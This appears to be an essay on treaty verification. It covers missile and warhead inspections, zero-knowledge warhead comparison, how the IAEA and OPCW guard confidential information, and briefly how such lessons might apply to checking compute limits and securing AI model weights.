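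The Soviet Union agreed to open the sliding roofs of SS-25 garages and bring the missiles outside, on request up to six times a year, so that satellites could see them. None of this would have found missiles at an undeclared site. The Americans tried instead to make hidden missiles less useful. The treaty banned flight tests, without which a secret force would slowly become unreliable. The United States also opposed, at first, letting the Soviet Union destroy missiles by launching them, because engineers could learn from the flights. It eventually accepted up to 100 such launches in the first six months, with almost no transmission of test data.

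The treaty also left out the warheads. Before destroying a missile, each side removed the nuclear device and the guidance system and kept them. The Soviet Union argued for destroying the warheads too, but the Americans said this would be seriously difficult to verify. Inspectors could watch workers crush a missile casing without learning much, but to confirm that a real warhead had been dismantled, they would have had to examine the object whose design both governments most wanted to hide.

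Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START or New START. That is a good record, but undetected violations can't be counted, and only a few attempts at serious cheating are known. The record is also not due to inspections alone. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but inspections under that treaty had ended thirteen years earlier, so the evidence must have come from other intelligence.

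### Counting warheads under a cover

START and New START limited long-range missiles that carried several warheads each, so inspectors had to look at the front section of a live missile. The host country first covered whatever it did not want them to see. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* gave the host the right to prepare the front section for viewing, either at the launcher or at a special site of its choice.

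START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The American Trident II submarine missile was assigned eight, so inspectors only needed to confirm that it carried no more than that. The United States put a single hard cover over all of the warheads, and Russian inspectors had fifteen minutes to look at it. The worry was that a cover mounted a little higher might leave room for more warheads.

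After a demonstration at a submarine base in Georgia in February 2005, the two sides agreed that inspectors could watch American staff use a ruler to measure the distance between the top of the cover and the top of the rocket motor below it. The US government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) sets the benchmark at 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the version, with a tolerance of three centimetres. If the average of two measurements fell within that range, inspectors would write that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit. They would have verified that the cover sat where it had in the demonstration, and inferred from this that the limit was met.

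Russia made similar concessions over its own covers. In 2007 the US government recorded an understanding that Russia would add measurements, visual checks and seals to inspections of the SS-25, to show that the cover was in its agreed position.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads counted the actual number on each missile, so confirming that a missile carried "no more than eight" was no longer enough. Hosts now covered the warheads individually, so inspectors could count the shapes under the covers without seeing the warheads themselves. If the host claimed that one of the shapes was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

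They could also read a serial number on the missile, which revealed nothing about how the missile worked. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the host to mark every missile with an identifier, using its own technology, and to give the other side the list. An inspector who found a missile with the wrong number, or a number that belonged at another base, would have had a specific discrepancy to raise.

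The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that each side could conduct ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites without them. START had allowed 28, but the new inspections combined tasks that had previously taken two visits. Inspectors who used all ten deployed-weapon inspections at missile sites, and checked one missile at random each time, would have had about a 65 per cent chance of catching a violation within a year if one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore best at finding large violations, which mattered more because a few extra warheads would make little difference to a total of 1,550.

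### The inspection that nobody requests

Limiting what inspectors see is harder at a chemical plant than at a missile base, which has a limited number of things to cover. A chemical plant may contain thousands of pipes, papers and samples, most of them unrelated to weapons and some commercially valuable. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the host and inspectors agree on site what the inspectors will see.

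The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of searching all of them, or admit only some members of the team. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists, so that the results don't reveal unrelated recipes. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a firm that will not show inspectors the contents of a tank might let them test the residue in a drain.

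Routine inspections under the convention take place at declared sites. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. This comes close to what the Americans abandoned in 1987. Soon after arriving in the country, inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site, but the host may take up to 108 hours to let them inside. Three-quarters of the treaty's executive council can stop a request they consider frivolous or abusive.

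No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking it. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it invited international experts to analyse samples in England but did not demand a visit to a Russian laboratory.

The access rules probably explain some of this reluctance. Four and a half days may be long enough to clear out a small laboratory, and managed access gives the host grounds to keep rooms closed. A government that asks for an inspection also has to say what it suspects and where, which may expose its spies. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared.

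*To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical 1988 Los Angeles Times article, made a related argument about the INF Treaty. If inspectors found nothing wrong, Washington might feel reassured, or it might decide that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. The article concluded that inspections inspire most confidence when people already believe the other side is complying. That conclusion is too pessimistic about Votkinsk, where inspectors checked every large shipment and a clean record gradually became informative. The conclusion fits a challenge inspection rather well, because that is a single visit, under a public accusation, to a host that has had time to prepare.

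The accusation deters states from requesting an inspection, because it damages relations with the accused state, which may demand an inspection in return. In nuclear inspection, by contrast, the IAEA itself can ask to see a suspicious location in the many states that have signed agreements called Additional Protocols, and it often does so after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker writes that these inspections face a much lower political bar and happen much more often. This suggests that chemical inspectors might achieve more if their own agency could make the request, even with the same limits on what they could see.

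A challenge inspection can deter only if a state might request one, and each year without a request makes that harder to believe. Some diplomats would say that the inspection still works as a threat. That is possible, but the lack of requests is not evidence for or against it.

### A machine that shows only pass or fail

Covers and negotiated routes work when inspectors can learn what they need from the outside of an object. They are not enough for a treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads. A container holding a warhead looks the same as one holding a dummy, and measuring the radiation that would distinguish them would also give inspectors information about the warhead's design.

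An information barrier measures a warhead but hides the reading from inspectors. The detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed enclosure with the warhead. The computer compares the reading with an agreed standard, and a green or red light outside shows whether the object passed. The standard may be a list of attributes, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether there is more than a certain mass of it, or a template, which is a stored reading from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Checking attributes is simpler but easier to fool with a dummy, since a lump of the right plutonium might pass. A template is harder to imitate, but the machine has to store detailed secret information about the warhead.

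Neither side has much reason to trust the box. The host fears that it contains a hidden recorder or transmitter that would give the inspectors the full reading. The inspectors fear that the display is rigged, perhaps to turn green whenever someone on the host's team presses a concealed button. Each side's fear is worse when the other side builds the box.

SIPRI concluded from American work with Russia that Russian technical and security experts would accept such technology only if the two countries developed it together. Joint design lets each side know what every part is for. To check that the machine matches the design, the two sides can build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. Rigging even one copy would risk exposure, which would be almost certain if the host rigged them all. Between visits, the machines can stay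 in a room that needs a key from each side, as inspectors' equipment did under the INF Treaty.

Inspectors still cannot properly examine the machine that measured the real warhead. Its memory might contain the secret, so the host will not let them take it away. They can inspect identical units, but if somebody altered this one after the random choice, the evidence stays with the host. The tapes at Votkinsk caused a similar but smaller problem, although there the secret was a missile stage and the two governments could settle the matter in a month.

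### Comparing warheads without taking a picture

In 2014 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They proposed a test in which the machine would never hold the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

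For example, suppose a host wants to show an inspector that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. In private, the host fills two bags so that either bag combined with either cup should total 100 marbles. The inspector chooses which bag to pair with which cup, pours each pair together and counts. If both totals are 100, the inspector has good evidence that the cups held the same number of marbles but does not know whether that number was 20 or 70.

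A dishonest host whose cups differ could prepare a different bag for each, but this works only if the inspector happens to pair each bag with its intended cup. The chance of that is one in two. With fresh bags each round, the host's chance of going undetected falls to about 3 per cent after five rounds and about one in a thousand after ten.

A host who cheats in the warhead test has at most a 50 per cent chance of passing one round. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, less accurately describes a successful round as giving a 50 per cent probability that the two objects are identical. That probability also depends on how suspicious the inspector was beforehand.

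In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of marbles. A source fires them at the object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Fewer neutrons get through thick or dense parts than thin ones, so the counts would ordinarily form a highly secret picture of the inside. The protocol prevents this picture from forming.

1. The host presents a reference warhead and one or more others, and claims that they are identical.
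2. With the inspector absent, the host loads sets of detectors with counts in advance. Each detector gets the number that, added to the neutrons expected through a genuine warhead, makes the same agreed total everywhere.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind each of the other items.
4. The source irradiates every item in the same way.
5. The inspector reads the detectors. If the items match and the preloads are honest, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

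For example, a detector with a preload averaging 3,000 counts, behind a part of the warhead that should let through 2,000 neutrons, would average 5,000 counts in total. The table adds two more detectors and shows what would happen if the host substituted a different object. The figures are illustrative.

| Position of the detector | Average preload | Expected through genuine warhead | Total | Expected through different object | Total |
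|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a dense part | 4,200 | 800 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,300 |
| Behind a thinner part | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,700 | 4,700 |
| Near the edge | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Neutron counts vary at random. If neutrons arrive independently, the typical spread is the square root of the average count, or about 71 for an average of 5,000. A genuine warhead of any shape therefore produces readings mostly between 4,930 and 5,070 in every position. A reading of 4,700 is below the expected total by more than four times the typical spread, which would happen by chance in a given detector less than once in ten thousand tests.

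The preload also has to vary at random. If the host loaded exactly 3,000 counts each time, all the variation in the total would come from the 2,000 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and the spread would be about 45. Behind the dense part it would be about 28. After enough repetitions, an inspector could use these spreads to reconstruct the picture. When the preload varies in the same way as the neutrons, the total has a spread of 71 everywhere, so the inspector can't tell one position from another.

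The protection fails when the objects do not match. The second total column in the table partly shows how the false object differs from the genuine one. A cheating host deserves little sympathy, but an honest host could lose secrets in the same way if somebody set a warhead down slightly crooked or loaded the wrong detector. The host therefore has a strong reason to rehearse privately first.

Small differences can also go unnoticed. A change of 50 counts would be too small to distinguish from the normal spread in a single detector's counts. Running the source four times as long would make the change four times as large but only double the spread, so longer runs let inspectors look for smaller differences.

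### From metal cubes to isotopes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the test built with arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The researchers fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through the cubes and recorded the result with bubble detectors, which contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid in a gel. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in place and can be counted later. The researchers could therefore preload a detector by exposing it to neutrons beforehand.

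The choice of detector removes much of the difficulty with information barriers, because there are no electronics that the host could rig after the inspector has chosen a set, or that the inspector could use to read the preload early. In the experiment, matching arrangements produced a flat result within the expected variation, while different arrangements left discrepancies that the team could detect. This showed that the physics works on simple objects, but the experiment could not show how the method would perform on a real warhead, with its mixture of materials and small differences in manufacture.

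Neutrons of a single high energy are also better at revealing shape and density than at telling one isotope from another. A dummy with the right shape, but made from a kind of uranium that is useless for bombs, might look much like the real thing. This is one reason to repeat the comparison at several neutron energies, which the design by Philippe and colleagues allows.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a method that tests for isotopes directly. Certain nuclei absorb high-energy light and re-emit it at characteristic energies. The host places a foil in the path of this signal and doesn't tell the inspector how much of each relevant isotope the foil contains. The detector records the combined signal from the warhead and the foil, and inspectors compare it with the one from a reference warhead.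 In the experiment, the method distinguished stand-ins for a genuine warhead from stand-ins for a hoax. However, it uses electronic detectors, so some of the earlier concerns about tampering apply again.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes using slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In simulations, the method could tell hollow spheres of bomb material apart without giving the inspector significant information about their shape or enrichment. In 2019, Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian reported a laboratory experiment based on the same principle. The 2017 design tests only the nuclear component. The paper suggests a way to check the surrounding explosives but leaves it to future work.

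That paper also describes a difficulty that could affect every method of this kind. Two genuine warheads of the same type may differ slightly. A test sensitive enough to detect the difference may fail an honest host and reveal something about its warheads, but making the test less sensitive makes it easier for a careful forger to pass.

### Hidden sites and false references

A zero-knowledge test compares the objects a host brings to it. If a state presents a thousand genuine warheads and keeps another hundred in a tunnel, all thousand will pass. The history of nuclear inspection suggests this is the more serious danger. Baker finds that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every known case the state abandoned its weapons programme, or others discovered it, before it produced a weapon, though Iraq came close. Better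 detectors at declared sites would not have helped, because finding hidden sites takes satellites, spies, defectors and visits to undeclared locations.

The test also cannot establish that the reference warhead is genuine. If the host supplies identical dummies, including the reference, they will all match. The 1989 neutron readings and the 2005 demonstration of the Trident cover had the same weakness, since the host provided the reference object. A plausible remedy is to let inspectors choose the reference at random from a missile on active duty, because a state that armed its missiles with dummies would give up part of its deterrent. But the inspectors would then have to keep the chosen warhead under seal and in view until the test, and the host would have to let them follow it through some of its most sensitive buildings.

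Finally, somebody has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. Suppose a test uses 1,000 detectors, and any reading more than three times the typical spread from the expected total counts as suspicious. A genuine warhead would produce two or three suspicious readings by chance. A looser limit would cause fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries. Physicists can calculate both risks for any limit, but a government still has to choose whether it would rather occasionally accuse an honest rival or let a dishonest one through.

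## International bodies that keep secrets

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) argues that an international body can sometimes promote cooperation better by keeping secrets than by publishing everything it learns. Governments that discover a hidden weapons site are often reluctant to say how they know. The book draws on cases like that of 1978, when American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept the evidence to themselves, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop or punish Pakistan.

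### The disclosure dilemma

Publishing intelligence lets other countries react to it. If a government releases a satellite photograph of another country's concealed nuclear plant, the next country to build one may put it underground. Carnegie and Carson call the resulting harm to the discloser "adaptation costs". The United States suffered this kind of harm after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Its photographs of Soviet missiles won it a great deal of support, but the director of the CIA reported in March 1963 that the publicity had impaired American intelligence collection.

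A state may also gain from disclosure, by exposing a rival's violation or by clearing itself or a friend. Carnegie and Carson call these gains "incrimination benefits". A state faces a disclosure dilemma only when it could both gain and lose from disclosure.

Companies' secrets create the same dilemma. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipyards' input costs because competitors could use them. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding evidence against itself. American officials had the same difficulty interpreting Saddam Hussein's refusal to open his palaces.

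When a government accuses a rival, others need the sensitive details to check the accusation, because the accuser has an interest in being believed. Publishing only the conclusion is therefore not enough, and neither is showing the details only to close allies. Carnegie and Carson point out that Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected bomb programme but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

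One solution is to give sensitive details to an international body with a confidentiality system, meaning the rules, staff vetting and infrastructure for receiving, using and protecting secrets. The body examines the evidence and announces only its conclusions. Governments then have to trust its judgement as well as its ability to keep secrets, because they can't see all the evidence.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, only the inspected state has secrets to protect. Here the accuser does too, and the same inspectorate may hold both sides' secrets.

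### From a tip to a public finding

Suppose a government takes satellite photographs of deliveries to a warehouse and intercepts a phone call suggesting that the building contains uranium enrichment equipment. It can't send its own officers to look inside, but the IAEA may be able to, because states see it as legitimate. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes intelligence agencies and inspectorates as complementary because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating and the inspectorates are better placed to confirm or disprove them.

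The government might begin by briefing a few senior officials in Vienna, who would store any papers it left with them in a locked safe. Larger amounts of information need more elaborate safeguards. When the World Trade Organization handled the dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, it kept the companies' data on stand-alone computers, limited access to a list of approved readers and heavily redacted its public reports.

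IAEA analysts would then test the tip against other evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, the agency compares each state's declaration with the combined evidence from inspections, commercial satellite images, databases on nuclear trade and smuggling, and other countries' intelligence. If the warehouse's owner had also bought specialised motors abroad, the tip would look stronger. If no other evidence supported it, the analysts would have to consider whether the informant was mistaken or the accusing government had planted the story.

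The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes rejects intelligence from a powerful member. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that they were forgeries, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said so publicly that March. The United States still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

If checks don't rule out the tip, inspectors can ask to visit the warehouse and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. A positive result would give the agency evidence of its own, which it could publish without mentioning the telephone call. Carnegie and Carson (2023) report in *Scared to Share* that the IAEA has often worked this way, starting with secret information and gradually finding evidence it could show to others.

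Good intelligence can start an investigation, but it doesn't determine the outcome. The agency's staff report to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations and must then report any violation to the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the agency has no established definition of non-compliance and that the board took more than two years to reach a formal finding against Iran.

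### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA began to use member states' intelligence in earnest after it missed Iraq's bomb programme. According to the Washington Institute, agency inspectors visited a few buildings at Tuwaitha, an Iraqi nuclear centre, for years before the 1991 war. After the war, they discovered an area of the site they had never entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work.

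The agency soon had a chance to do better in North Korea, which declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb material, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Some of the plutonium in any batch slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years.

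American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have concealed nuclear waste. Samples of this waste could have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, demanded a special inspection of both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. Blix's staff then showed the photographs to the agency's board in a closed session, and the board called for access.

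In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In April the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the agency never got the access it had asked for.

The photographs persuaded the board partly because they agreed with laboratory results that the agency had obtained itself, so board members didn't have to rely only on Washington's word. The United States also had to give up some secrecy, since even a closed meeting meant sharing the photographs with 35 governments. North Korea objected that the agency was acting on information from an enemy, and careful vetting could not have answered that complaint, because it was true. The intelligence exposed a false declaration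 but could not get inspectors into sites that North Korea kept closed. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* records that the discoveries in Iraq had already led many members of Congress to call for wider inspection powers.

### How two inspectorates guard information

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Its standard agreement with NPT members that have no nuclear weapons lets it share specific information about a country only with the board and with staff who need it for their duties. It can publish summaries about nuclear material if the board and the states concerned agree. A state can keep especially sensitive design drawings on its own premises and have inspectors study them there. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, requires the agency to maintain rules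 for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for breaches.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules on secrecy. Carnegie and Carson quote its general instruction that the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), "shall take every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. An annex to the treaty makes the director-general responsible for this. The OPCW classifies sensitive documents as restricted, protected or highly protected. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave, and inspectors must be appraised partly on how well they have kept secrets.

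The director-general must investigate any alleged breach. Staff who break the rules face disciplinary action, and in serious cases the director-general can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes involving both a member state and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its employees, so a company that lost a valuable recipe might receive no compensation even if the culprit is punished.

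States can also keep out inspectors they distrust. Under the chemical treaty, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector in writing. It can object later too, but it can't remove anyone from a team after being notified of that team's visit. The IAEA needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. This protects states against spies, but it also lets them exclude good inspectors. When Iran barred several inspectors in September 2023, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors there.

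These rules should work fairly well against a careless employee or one who wants to sell information. They are much weaker when a government organises the spying, as the CIA did within the inspection teams in Iraq, because an inspector who expects protection at home has less reason to fear dismissal.

Hacking creates a similar weakness. One official admitted to Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that the system still keeps out nearly everybody else, which is a reasonable answer for a trade dispute. But if a state is hiding something from one powerful rival, that rival may well be among the few that get in.

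### Does secrecy make these bodies work better?

In *Sensitive Information in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling sensitive information.

In their 2023 article, they tested whether such organisations perform better, using a smaller set of 53 major bodies. They counted an organisation as having a confidentiality system if it had document classification levels, staff rules on handling secrets, or designated secure storage. The performance scores ran from 0 to 1 and came from official government assessments. After allowing for each body's independence, age, number of staff and presence in the field, those with a system scored 0.177 higher on average. The margin of error is wide, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.30.

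That is a large difference on such a scale, but secrecy may not be the cause. The data cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether organisations improved after adopting a system. A well-run organisation is likely to have better document rules and to do other things better too. Governments also supplied the assessments, and they may think well of organisations that protect their secrets. Carnegie and Carson call the results suggestive.

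*Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) addresses the question more directly. It combined new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA with data on all known proliferation cases. It found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

But the agency's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the discoveries in Iraq, and either could have made governments more willing to share intelligence whatever the agency's rules were. Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that the end of the Cold War made such reforms politically possible, and it also removed some countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. The study supports the claim that confidentiality helps, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from confidentiality.

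The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a harder task than the IAEA, because a criminal court normally has to show the accused the evidence against them. The tribunal needed intelligence, but publishing it was dangerous. After Germany released photographs taken by drones, Serbian leaders had mass graves dug up and the remains scattered. The United States had helped to set up and fund the tribunal, but in the mid-1990s it withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to the killings. The chief prosecutor complained that this would prevent indictments.

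The tribunal responded by holding more witness hearings behind closed doors and using intelligence as "lead evidence", which points investigators towards other evidence. The United States then shared more intelligence, which helped the prosecutor to indict the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, in May 1999. But by then NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and the United States had much more to gain from an indictment than a few years earlier. Protection improved at the same time as the benefit of incrimination grew, and Carnegie and Carson's own theory predicts that either change would have increased disclosure.

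### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

A confidentiality system works only if the people who supply the secrets trust the organisation that keeps them. Some bodies have lost that trust through carelessness. In the 1990s, a UN peacekeeping mission in Somalia exposed sensitive information it had received, which infuriated the US Congress. Iran has made the more serious accusation that the IAEA helped Iran's enemies attack the country.

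On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, killing nuclear scientists and bombing nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Around the same time, Iranian officials and state media alleged that the agency had given Israel confidential information, including scientists' names. Iranian media also published what they described as captured Israeli documents, presenting them as proof that Grossi had worked closely with Israel. In early July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Tirone, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that month that Iran's nuclear-safety regulators had even stopped taking the agency's calls.

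No known independent investigation has confirmed the alleged leak. The published papers would not prove it even if they were genuine, since Israel is a member of the agency and its officials have ordinary reasons to correspond with Grossi. Israel also had other sources, including a large part of Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Some of the names were already public. The Security Council had listed Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, one of the scientists killed in June 2025, in a 2007 sanctions resolution. Israel therefore did not need a leak from the agency, though there may still have been one.

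Grossi rejected a related charge, that an agency report had given Israel its pretext. He asked on American television who could believe that a report had caused the war, and added that its contents were not new. In May 2025 the agency had itself reported what it called conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

Iran can reasonably fear a leak without proving that one has happened. The rules allow the agency to give its board specific information about a country, and the United States sits on the board. In a message that appears in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iran's mission complains that the board can't address the causes of the crisis because it includes "the aggressor". Some of Iran's other claims about the board are self-serving, but this one identifies a real difficulty. The confidentiality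 rules assume that the board's members are fit to receive sensitive information, but the United States had bombed the sites that the information describes.

Attempts to restore inspections have mostly failed. Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure in September 2025, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but Iran declared the agreement void that November after the agency's board passed another resolution criticising it. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In June the American president and vice-president said that inspectors would return under a memorandum between the United States and Iran. Iran's foreign ministry denied agreeing to this, according to *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026), published by FDD, an American institute that favours a hard line on Iran.

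The dispute had changed little by the autumn. Grossi told the board in September that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports. Iran answered that routine inspections under continuing attack were "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. At the Security Council in October, Grossi asked for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that the agency had not been inside Iran's key nuclear facilities since June 2025.

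On 19 November 2026 Iran was still refusing unlimited inspections. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Better security might not be enough, as the inspectors' main question in Iran shows. When the war began in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the level that weapons designers prefer. The agency wants to know where that uranium is and whether any is missing. Iran may have moved some of it to escape bombing, so its location is also what an attacker would most like to know.

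Carnegie and Carson's method depends on separating a conclusion from the sensitive details behind it. The agency could try this by announcing only that it had seen all the uranium. But its inspectors would have to travel to the material, so Iran would risk foreign satellites following their cars, even if every inspector were discreet.

### Who chooses the evidence, and who can check it

Even a perfectly secure inspectorate sees only the intelligence that governments choose to share. Governments have little reason to incriminate themselves or their allies, and nobody outside can tell what they have held back. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, which has led the agency to examine American adversaries such as Iran more closely than allies such as Pakistan.

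The comparison with Pakistan is slightly unfair to the IAEA. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the agency inspects only particular facilities there and has no general right to search for others. The underlying concern is still sound, because a government with many satellites can influence which countries come under suspicion without lying.

An inspectorate with its own spies would depend less on such governments. Carnegie and Carson think states would almost never allow this, because they would expect to become targets themselves. Commercial satellite images are a more realistic alternative. They let the agency look at places that no member government has mentioned, but they can't replace an informant or an intercepted call.

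Governments may also have a less respectable reason for keeping violations quiet. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* raises the concern that publicity can weaken a treaty by revealing how many states are cheating and making each violation look more threatening to the violator's neighbours. States that want to preserve the treaty may therefore expose some cheats and stay silent about others. This could be prudent, but other members may then trust the treaty more than they would if they knew the facts.

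The public has an even harder time judging the findings. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy increases the risk of corruption, or at least the appearance of it. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had spent a decade redesigning the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes even to its member states. Those governments could not easily tell whether an unwelcome question from the agency came from a neutral method or a rival's tip.

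Carnegie and Carson suggest several remedies. An organisation can publish its procedures for handling secret evidence without publishing the evidence. They report that IAEA staff made more effort to explain the agency's procedures after critics accused it of bias. An organisation can also recruit from many countries, let members approve its staff, and release reports with the sensitive passages removed. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments can't convince anyone by leaving out the details, but when an international organisation does so, somebody without a direct stake in the accusation has read the missing passages. A redacted report from the IAEA is therefore more convincing than one from Washington, though only to people who already trust the IAEA.

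They also propose releasing secret material after months or years, when most of it has become harmless. Staff who expect historians to read their files have a reason to judge fairly. Delayed release would suit the intelligence on North Korea, because a satellite photograph from 1993 reveals little about what satellites can do now. It would help much less with Iran's uranium, because publishing its location will be dangerous for as long as somebody might bomb it.

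## Checking AI rules without exposing the models

Iran's uranium is hard to inspect partly because an enemy could bomb it. AI models pose a different problem because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. If a government lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, a thief could copy a model's weights, and the government might not find out because the original would still be there.

### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

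*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biology laboratories. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is hard to hide, because it needs a lot of power, cooling and networking. But like a laboratory, it may be used for permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work in the same building. An inspector who asked how the operators had used their chips could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the armed forces.

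Many proposals set their limits in compute because inspectors might be able to measure it, but algorithms keep improving, so compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose the number of calculations needed to train an equally capable model halved every year. After three years, a run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ calculations would match one that used to take 10²⁷, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, and nobody would have to declare it. Daley adds that developers can make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

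*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because otherwise progress in one could make up for limits on the others. Such a rule would be much more intrusive, since inspectors can count chips without learning what anyone is working on, but they can't check a ban on certain research without looking at the research. Daley takes a less ambitious approach and treats a compute threshold as a source of early warning. Governments would have to revise that threshold as the technology changed.

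### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights, based on which attackers the developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the world's most capable state agencies, and level 5 the operations those agencies care about most.

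In an agreement between the United States and China, each side's inspectors would come from a government in the top two classes of attacker. A treaty might therefore need stronger security than an ordinary business does.

Companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses, so outsiders mostly have to judge from the equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. That warning is about hardware and doesn't show what level of security any particular company has reached.

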